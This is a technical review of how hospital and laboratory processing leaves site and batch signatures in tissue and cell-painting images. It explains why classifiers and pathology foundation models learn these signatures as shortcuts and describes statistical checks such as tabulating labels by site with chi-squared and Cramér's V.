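# Site and batch artifacts in tissue and cell imaging: why models learn them, and how to detect, limit and test for them

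## How tissue and cell images acquire traces of site and batch

In June 2026 BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute at the Technical University of Berlin, described a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal. The model made this error because the tissue came from a hospital it had learned to associate with healthy samples.

These models use images from histopathology, which examines thin slices of stained tissue mounted on glass, and from high-content microscopy, which uses automated microscopes to photograph cultured cells under many treatments. Both kinds of image record the biology along with traces of how people made the image. A site (or centre) is the hospital, laboratory or biobank that prepared or supplied a sample, and a batch is a group of samples that a laboratory processed together. A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of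 images that comes from how people made them rather than from biology. A sample's site signature is the combination of image traits that identifies its site. These differences would be harmless if every site sent the same mix of cases. When the mix varies, site becomes a confounder, a factor associated with both the image and the label, and a model can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used.

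### From biopsy to image file

The first differences arise before the tissue reaches a laboratory. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists biopsy technique among the things that vary between centres. Once removed, tissue deteriorates until a fixative stops it. Pathologists call this interval cold ischaemia, and *Tissue management in precision medicine* recommends keeping it under six hours if tissue structure matters. Formalin, the usual fixative, penetrates tissue at about 1 mm an hour and begins to act only where it has reached. The middle of a large surgical specimen can therefore remain unfixed for hours, while formalin reaches the core of a needle biopsy quickly.

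Some laboratories freeze the fresh tissue instead, which is fast but lets ice crystals tear small holes in it. Formalin-fixed tissue is embedded in paraffin wax. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each method leaves its own artefacts. The length of fixation also affects how the tissue looks. *Pre-Analytical Variables in Digestive Cancer Pathology* compared four samples at each of four fixation settings and found that nuclear detail changed with the setting (p = 0.001).

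A technician then cuts the wax block into sections. Laboratories choose the thickness themselves, usually between 2 and 5 µm. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* (2025), Shah, Polónia and colleagues measured how thickness affects the image. They took normal thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens, and one technician cut every block on one microtome at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm. The team stained all the slides in a single batch and scanned them on one machine, so little besides thickness varied. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier, with more contrast between neighbouring pixels. Measured nuclear size increased with thickness up to 4 µm, probably because a thicker cut is more likely to contain the widest part of the nucleus. The thinnest and thickest sections fall outside routine practice, but the average brightness of the nuclei differed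 significantly from the 3 µm reference even at 2 µm and 5 µm, which are both ordinary settings.

Unstained sections are almost transparent. The standard stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue or purple, with eosin, which turns the cytoplasm and the material between cells pink. *StainCUT*, a paper on evening out stain colour, reports that the result depends on the dye's concentration and manufacturer, the temperature and the staining time. These factors also alter the colour within a single laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes a test in which Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of the two dyes differed by an average of 0.47% within a day and 8.32% between days, so slides stained on different days can form separate batches in colour.

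Slides can also have air bubbles under the coverslip, folds, tears and dust (*Impact of data quality on deep learning prediction of spatial transcriptomics*), as well as ink marks made by pathologists. *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* compared prostate slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and molecular data from many sites, with a second prostate collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, artefacts other than poor focus or staining scored 0.34 in TCGA and 0.1 in the other set, and many of the unusable regions were ink. Storage also leaves traces. In *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected*, Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022) link the age of the stained slide and of the paraffin block to less accurate image analysis.

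The scanner produces a whole-slide image, often about 100,000 pixels across, which software cuts into small squares called tiles before passing them to a model. Scanners differ in colour, density and noise. In *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*, a study of a different stain, one scanner's images looked warm, another's looked cold, and a third's had more background noise. Pathologists can generally interpret images despite such differences. Each of the three institutions used its own scanner, so the comparison can't separate the scanner's effect from the effects of earlier steps in handling the slides. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* notes that stain and scanner also interact.

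Finally, compression discards fine detail to save space. Many scanner systems use JPEG at a quality setting of 80% or an equivalent, according to *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*. Stronger compression discards more detail. In *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, a score of similarity to the original image (1 means identical) fell from 0.994 at a compression rate of 5 to 0.729 at a rate of 80. The model in the stress test performed well until the JPEG quality setting fell below 15%. This result has little bearing on site signatures, since a model can tolerate compression and still use it to tell two hospitals apart. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG quality strongly confounded classification in TCGA.

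### Separating the scanner from the laboratory

In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of some of these steps. They gathered 427 H&E slides of melanoma, one per patient, from five German institutes and trained the same type of network on four tasks unrelated to diagnosis. They deliberately limited the training so that the network would learn only conspicuous traits.

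To isolate the effect of the scanner, the researchers scanned 54 slides on both a Zeiss and a Hamamatsu machine and matched the resolution. The network distinguished the two every time. Because the glass slides were the same, only the scanner and its software can explain this. To isolate the effect of the laboratory, the researchers took slides from four institutes, all scanned on Zeiss machines. The network reached a balanced accuracy (the success rate averaged over the classes) of 97.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The scanner type cannot explain this result, and the researchers suggest sectioning, fixing, staining and mounting as causes. The study does not establish whether the four institutes also treated different kinds of patient.

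The date of preparation was harder to learn. For slides made two years apart at the same institute, balanced accuracy ranged from 56.1% to 83.5%, depending on the institute and the years, where guessing would score 50%. If slow fading of the dyes were the cause, the figures would presumably be similar for every pair of years. The authors suspect that the staining protocol changed between the years that were easy to tell apart.

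The fourth variable was the patient's age, and the network separated patients aged 48 or under from those over 78 with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. This difference comes from the skin itself rather than the laboratory, because skin loses elastin and collagen over a lifetime and the loss is visible under the microscope.

### From seeded cells to a Cell Painting profile

Cell-culture images pick up traces of site and batch at about as many points as tissue images do. The most widely used assay, Cell Painting, is used to study how a perturbation, such as a drug or the disabling of a gene, changes the form of cells. Six fluorescent dyes mark eight cell components, including the nucleus, the mitochondria and the cytoskeleton, and a microscope photographs the cells in five channels. Software then reduces the images to a profile, typically thousands of measurements of size, shape, intensity and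 texture.

Batch differences begin with seeding. If one run starts with more cells per well, or the cells divide faster that week, they end up more crowded, which changes their shape. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) lists seeding and growth rate among the things that vary unintentionally even within one laboratory.

The cells grow on plates of 384 or 1,536 wells, and each well is a separate experiment. A well's position on the plate can affect the results, for example because wells at the rim lose water faster than wells in the middle. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) treats position as a separate source of batch effects. In many screens a treatment occupies the same well on every replicate plate, so its effect is confounded with that of position. Varying the layout between replicate plates can prevent this.

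During staining, a new lot of dye or a slightly stronger solution brightens or dims a channel across the whole plate. The microscope's lamp intensity and calibration then affect the image, as does its uneven lighting, which leaves the corners darker than the centre.

These levels are nested, with wells on a plate, plates in a run and runs in a laboratory, and differences tend to be larger at the higher levels. *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images*, which defines a batch as the plates imaged on the same day, notes that batch effects are usually larger between batches or laboratories than between wells on one plate. Arevalo and colleagues found a similar pattern. The experimental run was the dominant technical factor within one laboratory, the laboratory was dominant when they pooled data from three laboratories with the same model of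 microscope, and the microscope was dominant when they pooled data from different microscopes.

Plates in cell screens normally include control wells that receive only DMSO, the solvent used for the drugs. Cells of the same line should look alike in these wells wherever they were grown, so differences among them directly show technical variation. Archives of patient tissue have no comparable control, so technical variation is harder to isolate in pathology.

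### When the patients differ as well

Hospitals treat different people. Howard and colleagues examined six cancers in more than 3,000 TCGA patients and compared sites that had submitted at least 20 slides. In breast cancer, every demographic variable they tested differed between sites, as did hormone-receptor status, molecular subtype, mutation of the TP53 gene and three-year progression-free survival. The disease progressed within three years in most patients at only two sites, ILSBio and Christiana. The University of Chicago was the only site where most patients were of African ancestry. Tumour stage differed between sites in all six cancers.

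Cancer types are distributed just as unevenly across sites. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, traced 8,579 TCGA slides to 141 sites, of which about 57 had supplied only one cancer type. A model that can recognise one of those sites can therefore infer the cancer type from the site alone.

Real differences between patients can also be hard to tell apart from technical ones. *How to learn with intentional mistakes* compared two sites that contributed ovarian cancers to TCGA and found that patients from one were younger and lived longer. Older ovarian tissue contains more collagen and less elastin, which changes how it cuts, so it may crack or section unevenly. If so, a difference in patients' ages would look like poor technique on the slide.

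de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, reserve the word "confounding" for irrelevant outside influences such as staining and equipment. Schmitt and colleagues use "batch effect" more broadly, to include biology that has no bearing on the task, such as age. It is clearer to keep "batch effect" for technical differences and use "confounder" for both kinds, because both can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose hospital A is a referral centre that sends mostly advanced tumours, while hospital B sends mostly early ones. If A stains darker, dark stain predicts advanced disease in the pooled data. If A's patients are also older, real biological signs of age in the tissue predict it too. Both rules fail at a hospital C that stains darkly and treats older patients with early tumours. Removing the stain difference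 loses nothing useful, but removing the signs of age may also remove information about the disease.

Howard and colleagues argue that the site signal in TCGA is mostly technical. A network they trained to identify the site from clinical variables alone reached an average AUROC of 0.623, while networks that used the images came close to 1. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

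They also ran a simulation on breast cancer slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, which removes most differences between sites. They picked 23 slides to represent a separate site and trained networks to find them among 69. In some runs they filled the 23 with tumours that lacked the oestrogen receptor, a biological difference visible in the tissue. In others they shifted the hue, saturation and brightness of the slides by up to 5%. The 23 were easier to find when they contained more receptor-negative tumours, but this relationship broke down as more of the slides carried the colour shift. When all 23 carried it, the AUROC was 1.00. An artificial colour shift is probably easier to detect than real stain variation, and receptor status is only one biological trait. The simulation therefore makes it plausible that stain alone could produce signatures as strong as TCGA's,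 but it doesn't establish whether it did.

Image statistics suggest that slides from different sites differ in more than colour. Howard and colleagues computed two families of measures for each slide. First-order measures, such as the mean and spread of the red, green and blue values, do not depend on where pixels lie. Second-order measures describe texture. They are computed from a table $P$, in which $P_{i,j}$ is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels $i$ and $j$. Contrast is $\sum_{i,j} P_{i,j}(i-j)^2$, which is large when neighbours differ sharply. Angular second moment is $\sum_{i,j} P_{i,j}^2$, which is large when the texture is even, so that a few pairings dominate. For each measure, Howard and colleagues calculated an F-statistic, which compares the variation between sites with the variation within them.

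All the measures differed between sites. In breast cancer (888 slides, 14 sites), every texture measure separated the sites more strongly than any colour measure did, even after Howard and colleagues standardised the stain. The texture result is hard to interpret because texture has both technical and biological causes. Section thickness changes texture, as Shah and colleagues showed, and so does blur. But Howard and colleagues had reduced the slides to 5 µm per pixel, at which a nucleus covers only a pixel or two, so their measures must also partly reflect the biological architecture of the tumour. They still regard stain as a primary cause of the site differences, but acknowledge that stain and JPEG compression may be confounded.

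### The main datasets and the vocabulary of embeddings

TCGA holds more than 20,000 digital slides. Every sample identifier contains a two-character code for the submitting institution and cancer type, which makes research on site signatures possible. Much less information is available about how the slides were prepared and scanned. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports that its team could not establish how the sites had prepared their samples or which scanner models they had used, and that the highest available magnification varied between ×20 and ×40. For the prostate slides, *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* lists a mix of Aperio and Hamamatsu scanners.

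Camelyon is narrower. It contains images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at Dutch hospitals, and the task is to find metastases, some of them tiny, as *SliDL* notes. Because it covers one tissue and one task, the hospital's effect on the images is easier to isolate.

The main resource for cells is JUMP Cell Painting, which a consortium of companies and non-profit organisations released in 2023. Its principal dataset covers 116,753 compounds, 15,142 overexpressed genes and 7,977 knocked-out genes. Twelve or thirteen laboratories, depending on the count, produced it and deliberately used different equipment. *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning* lists five microscope systems and image sizes from 970 × 970 to 1,080 × 1,280 pixels. Every batch included a plate of the same 302 compounds. The overlap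 is partial for most other compounds, as *Confounder-aware foundation modeling for accurate phenotype profiling in cell imaging* reports for the five laboratories whose data it used. The fewer laboratories tested a compound, the more closely its images are tied to those laboratories' signatures.

Much current work on these datasets starts from a foundation model, a large network that its developers pretrain on unlabelled images and that others reuse for many tasks. *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* reports that UNI was pretrained on about 100,000 whole-slide images and Virchow on nearly 1.5 million. Such a model turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Similar images should receive similar lists, but models differ in which similarities their embeddings reflect most. BIFOLD's researchers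 found that Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles grouped first by hospital, whereas Virchow2's grouped first into tumour and normal tissue. To find out what information an embedding holds, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the embeddings as input while the large model stays frozen. They can use the same embeddings to train one probe to predict cancer and another to predict the hospital.

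## Why a model learns to use the site

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training data, and it doesn't distinguish answers based on tissue from answers based on a hospital's stain. When site and label correlate, using the site lowers the error. Models also come to depend on the site when the tissue alone would be enough, because of how networks learn and how developers pretrain them.

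### When following the site is the best policy

Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of slides from two hospitals. Cancer is present in 90% of the slides from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B. At both hospitals, a tissue feature that helps with the diagnosis appears in 80% of cancer slides and 20% of the others. The stain on each slide shows which hospital made it.

Bayes' rule combines the two clues. Before anyone looks at the tissue, the odds of cancer for a slide from A are 90 to 10, or 9. Finding the feature multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

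| Slide | Odds from the site | Factor from the tissue | Combined odds | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, feature present | 9 | 4 | 36 | 97% |
| A, feature absent | 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 69% |
| B, feature present | 1/9 | 4 | 0.44 | 31% |
| B, feature absent | 1/9 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 3% |

The best rule is to answer "cancer" whenever the odds of cancer exceed 1. This rule gives "cancer" for every slide from A and "no cancer" for every slide from B, regardless of the tissue. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a rule based on tissue alone. Learning to follow the site is therefore not an error by the standard the developer set.

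At a new hospital whose slides look like hospital A's but where only 10% show cancer, the model would label every slide as cancer and be right on 10% of them, while the tissue rule would still be right on 80%. Even at hospital A, the site rule is of little use because it gives every patient the same diagnosis.

The site overrides the tissue when it is the stronger clue. In this example, the best decision depends only on the site once A's share of cancer passes 80%, the accuracy of the tissue feature. If the feature were 95% accurate instead, the odds of cancer for a slide from A without it would be 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.47, and the best decision would follow the tissue. Tasks with weak visible evidence, such as predicting a mutation from an H&E slide, are therefore the most exposed to this problem.

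Howard and colleagues found what looks like a real case of this among TCGA's breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, where most patients were of African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago patients significantly more often than networks trained on no Chicago slides. The comparison covered 2,206 tiles but only 20 patients, just three of them of European ancestry, so it illustrates the mechanism but is too small to measure the effect well.

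This explanation only works if the site adds information that the tissue lacks, and in many tasks it doesn't. For example, a pathologist can usually tell from the image whether a tile contains metastatic cells. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use the term "perfect stable feature" for a feature that determines the label and has the same relation to it everywhere. When the tissue provides such a feature, the best possible classifier doesn't need the site, even on the biased training data, but trained networks often use the site anyway.

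### Features that are easy to extract

One explanation is that networks weigh features both by how reliably they indicate the label and by how easily the network can extract them from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity and availability.

To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data with two features. The "core" feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The "shortcut" was at most equally reliable but more available, because they multiplied it by a larger factor before mixing both features into a list of 100 numbers. Some reliance on the shortcut can be rational when two features correlate, so they compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier:

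$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance here is the model's agreement with the shortcut minus its agreement with the core feature. The bias ranges from −1 to 1. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one illustrated case. Deeper networks and networks with nonlinear units were more biased, while linear models were relatively unbiased.

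They also derived a formula for the trade-off using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn. Let $a_i$ be the factor that makes feature $i$ available, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, which grows with predictivity. For a network with one layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, the difference in sensitivity to the two features has the sign of

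$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The feature with the larger product of availability and $\mu$ therefore has more influence. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. By this formula, the weaker feature has more influence if it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The derivation assumes little spread within each class and replaces the exact kernel with a simpler one, so it predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

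Hermann and colleagues found similar results with images. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square on a blank background, with the colour of each shape carrying one of the two features. The network relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. They also used photographs of birds in which land or water backgrounds correlated with the type of bird. As that correlation rose, accuracy on birds against the background unusual for their type fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy.

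A hospital's stain affects nearly every pixel of tissue, and a network can detect it from average colour, whereas a small metastasis may occupy only a few cells and has to be recognised by shape and arrangement. In this respect the stain is more like the background of a bird photo than the bird. This is an analogy, because Hermann and colleagues did not test tissue, but they did manipulate pixel coverage and colour.

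### Why training keeps a shortcut it does not need

Linear models are relatively unbiased, but Puli and colleagues show that they can fail even when a perfect feature is available. This matters for pathology, where developers often train only a linear probe on frozen embeddings.

Their artificial data resembles the two-hospital example, except that the equivalent of the tissue feature is a number that always equals the label. A second number, the shortcut, matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger. The other 298 numbers in each input are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still not above chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

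The cause lies in the loss function. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a model output $f(x)$, the usual loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

The margin, $y f(x)$, is positive when the answer is right and larger when the model is more confident. The loss keeps shrinking as margins grow but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the model gets every training example right. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, for a linear model, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

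Keeping weights small favours large features, because a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut moves the output as far as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the 1,000 examples, but the model can correct those by memorising their noise. With 298 noise values per example, some combination of weights moves these exceptions to the correct side of the decision boundary and barely changes the output for the other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

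Hermann and colleagues' data had no such noise, which probably explains why their linear models behaved better. Tissue embeddings are closer to Puli and colleagues' setting. They often have a thousand or more dimensions, and in a biased collection the exceptions, such as cancer slides from hospital B, may come from a handful of patients, so a probe can memorise those patients' peculiarities.

If large margins are the cause, discouraging them should help. Puli and colleagues tried four loss functions that penalise margins beyond a certain size. One of them brought the linear model's test accuracy on the artificial data close to 100%. On the bird photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. This improvement is useful, but about 20% to 24% of the photographs in that group were still misclassified.

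Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that max-margin behaviour is not the only major cause. They treat the training data as clusters of similar examples, such as "cancer from A" or "no cancer from A", and analyse a linear network trained with squared error, a loss that does not keep pushing margins higher. Directions for large clusters have large eigenvalues, and the error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The network therefore first learns what distinguishes the large clusters.

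Longer training does not remove the imbalance. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{s^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and $s^2$ is the average variance within clusters. In the two-hospital example, the common combinations each make up 45% of the slides and the rare ones 5%. If every centre is at distance 1 and the variance is 1, the weights are 0.31 for the common combinations and 0.05 for the rare ones. If the variance is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Majority clusters therefore dominate much more when examples within a cluster vary a lot than when they look nearly identical.

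The two theories differ mainly in the data they assume. In Puli and colleagues' example, the perfect feature has no variation within a class, so a model with equal margins can rely on it alone, whereas Lim and colleagues allow every cluster some spread. Tumours vary from patient to patient, so real pathology data is probably closer to the second case, and changing the loss function alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Both sets of theorems concern linear models, although Lim and colleagues also found the same pattern in a ResNet-18, where shortcuts were less predictive than the intended features but more available.

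### What self-supervised pretraining learns

Both theories start from fixed features. In much of pathology, those features come from a foundation model, so its pretraining determines how prominent the site is in them before anyone trains a probe.

Self-supervised pretraining uses no diagnoses. In the contrastive version, software makes two altered copies, or views, of the same tile, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network must give the two views similar embeddings and give other tiles different ones. For a view with embedding $z_i$ and its partner $z_j$, the loss is

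$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i^{\top} z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i^{\top} z_k)}$$

where the sum runs over the partner and the other tiles. Any trait that the two views share and the other tiles lack will lower this loss. Stacke, Unger and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications*, explain what follows for H&E images. If the alterations are too weak, both views keep the original colour, and the network can match them by colour instead of by tissue. If the alterations are too strong, they destroy the biological detail as well. The network also has no need to learn every shared trait, only enough of them to complete the matching.

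The choice of comparison tiles also affects whether a model learns to use the site. When most of them come from other hospitals, the model can rule out most wrong matches by stain alone. A tile of different tissue from the same hospital is harder to rule out, because the stain no longer helps. No single set of alterations suits every task, since a trait that is irrelevant to one may matter to another. Colour is a nuisance when detecting tumours on H&E slides, but it shows the result in stains that mark a particular protein.

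This analysis applies less directly to many newer pathology models, which use other self-supervised methods. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) argue more broadly that self-supervised learning favours any recurring structure in the images, whether technical or biological. Their measurements fit this view. They compared 20 pathology models with a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, whose embeddings were the least informative about both the hospital and the presence of tumour. Pretraining on tissue seems to have strengthened both signals, although the models also differ in size and design.

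Pretraining can also make site information very easy for a model to use. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* that the directions along which embeddings vary most also separate hospitals well. This closely resembles the artificial data that Puli and colleagues built, in which the shortcut has a larger scale than the feature that matters.

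### Changing the correlation on purpose

A model may fail at a new hospital because it used a shortcut or because the new patients are harder to diagnose. Kömen and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly, using slides from the two hospitals in Camelyon16, Radboud in Nijmegen and the University Medical Center in Utrecht. They took embeddings from nine foundation models and trained linear probes to classify tiles as tumour or normal. Each training set contained 30,000 tiles, half from each hospital and half of them tumour, and only the pairing of hospital and label changed between sets.

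| Tumour share, Radboud tiles | Tumour share, Utrecht tiles | Correlation (Cramér's V) | Slides in each rarer combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 2 |
| 83% | 17% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Cramér's V measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With two equally large hospitals and two equally common labels, V equals the difference between the hospitals' tumour shares, so it is 0.8 in the earlier two-hospital example.

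All four conditions used the same test set, which reversed the training pattern, with normal tiles only from Radboud and tumour tiles only from Utrecht. A probe that used only tissue would score equally well in every condition, but one that had learned to use only the site would get every test tile wrong.

With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. It fell as the correlation rose, with clear losses at 83/17, and at 100/0 it dropped below chance, to roughly 20–50% depending on the model. The test tiles never changed, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline. The probes probably still used some tissue information at 100/0, because otherwise accuracy would have been closer to zero. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow lost somewhat less accuracy at the intermediate correlations, even though newer models generally had stronger site signatures. Standardising the stain colour improved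 accuracy most in the two most biased conditions, but accuracy at 100/0 stayed below chance.

Some of the loss at 83/17 would occur even with an optimal classifier. Suppose the tissue evidence is a continuous score with a bell-shaped distribution that alone gives 95% accuracy. The best rule for the training data would set a lower threshold for tumour at Radboud, where the odds of tumour are 5 to 1, and a higher one at Utrecht. On the reversed test set, that rule would be about 88% accurate. Kömen and colleagues cite Hermann and colleagues' work on availability as a possible explanation for their results, but they did not compare the probes with an optimal classifier, so the experiment does not show whether the probes relied on the site more than an optimal classifier would.

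The experiment was also small, with 30,000 training tiles from 12 slides and 10,000 test tiles from four. The five repetitions used the same slides, so the reported spread does not include variation from the choice of slides. At 83/17, a single Radboud slide supplied all the normal tiles from that hospital, and a probe could easily have memorised that slide's peculiarities.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) later found similar declines in a larger study that classified whole slides instead of tiles. It tested six foundation models on four datasets of skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two hospitals. The study raised V from 0 to 1 in the training data, kept the test data uncorrelated, and repeated each setting with ten random training samples in each of five data splits. Across models and datasets, accuracy fell as the correlation rose,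 so combining many tiles into one prediction does not cancel the effect. Two models trained on text as well as images, CONCH and KEEP, remained accurate on TCGA breast cancer even at high correlations, but that dataset contained only 39 slides of the rarer tumour type.

Differences between models provide evidence about availability. Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 models, using a procedure from a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues. On the Camelyon data, nearly all the models' embeddings held enough information to identify both tumour and hospital with high accuracy, but the models differed in which signal dominated. In some, a tile lay closer to tiles of the same tissue type from another hospital. In others, it lay closer to tiles of a different tissue type from its own hospital. The more the tissue signal dominated, the less accuracy a probe lost as the correlation rose,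 with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The link was weaker (0.64 to 0.85) at hospitals absent from the training data, where failure can have other causes. These results fit the theory's prediction, but they come from comparing existing models, not from an experiment on availability.

Site differences can also contribute to ordinary classification errors. When de Jong and colleagues examined mistakes in classifying cancer types with ten foundation models, they traced them to images of other classes from the same hospital.

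### Adding a stain to one hospital's slides

Howard and colleagues ran a simulation on University of Pittsburgh slides in which networks had to find a group of 23 slides. An artificial colour shift competed directly with a biological clue, the absence of the oestrogen receptor. The researchers chose receptor status because networks can detect it well from H&E images. The other 46 slides all came from receptor-positive tumours and had no colour shift.

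Standardising colour did not remove the effect of the shift. When every slide in the group had the shift, greyscale conversion was the most effective method, but it lowered the AUROC only from 1.00 to 0.934, perhaps because the shift had also changed brightness.

The colour shift was enough for the networks to identify the group, but it is less clear whether they stopped using receptor status. A second clue could not raise an AUROC of 1.00, and Howard and colleagues did not test the networks on slides where colour and receptor status indicated different groups. Kömen and colleagues did run that kind of test, with hospital and tumour.

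### When site and label coincide completely

In the 100/0 condition of Kömen and colleagues' experiment, tissue class and site were perfectly confounded because every tumour tile came from Radboud and every normal tile from Utrecht. A model could label every training tile correctly either by detecting cancer cells or by recognising the site, and collecting more slides in the same pattern would not separate the two rules. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on the learner's own tendencies, which favour the most available feature.

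The problem is worse when the tissue evidence is imperfect. If a tissue feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and the site does so 100% of the time, a model fits the training data better by using the site.

Holding back some of the slides for validation gives no protection, because hospital and label are paired in them just as they are in the training slides. Kömen and colleagues selected their probes on validation tiles with this same pairing, so a probe that used only the site would have scored perfectly. Removing everything that predicts the hospital would not help either, because it would also remove everything that predicts the label.

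Part of a dataset can be perfectly confounded even when the whole looks varied. For example, many TCGA sites supplied only one cancer type, so cancer types cannot be compared within those sites. The same thing happens in cell imaging when a laboratory puts all the treated wells on one plate and all the controls on another. A difference between the plates could then come from the drug or from the staining, and no analysis of those images alone can determine which. Separating biological from technical effects requires images of the missing combinations, such as normal tissue from Radboud or untreated cells on the treated plate, or reliable outside knowledge of which traits are technical.

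## Testing whether images and model features reveal their origin

A model can use the site as a shortcut only if the label correlates with the site and the images reveal the site. Developers can check both conditions before training a diagnostic model. Testing whether a model's features reflect the site more than the tissue when the two conflict takes more work.

### Tabulating the label by site

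The simplest check is to count the slides with each label at each site, which requires no image analysis. If a label's share of slides barely differs between sites, even a strong site signature does little to help a model predict that label. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting this comparison in any study that pools slides from several hospitals. In TCGA, they found that the share of head and neck cancers with human papillomavirus differed between sites, as did the share of lung cancers with a rearranged ALK gene.

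They used the chi-squared test, which compares the observed count $O$ in each cell of the table with the count $E$ that would be expected if label and site were unrelated. Cramér's V, introduced earlier, rescales the result:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(q-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of slides, and $q$ is the smaller of the number of labels and the number of sites. Three invented datasets, each with two hospitals, show why developers need V as well as the p-value.

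| Slides per hospital | Share with cancer at each hospital | χ² | p-value | V | Accuracy of guessing from the site alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% and 10% | 128 | below 0.001 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 55% and 45% | 20 | below 0.001 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 5 | 80% and 20% | 3.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 80% |

With 1,000 slides per hospital, a gap between 55% and 45% is highly significant, but a model would gain little from it. With five slides per hospital, a strong association is not significant, and the chi-squared test is unreliable for counts this small. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that always predicts the site's most common label. An image model that does no better than this rule may have learned nothing except the site. If many sites are small, developers should calculate the rule's accuracy on held-out patients, because otherwise the rule is always right for a site with one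 patient.

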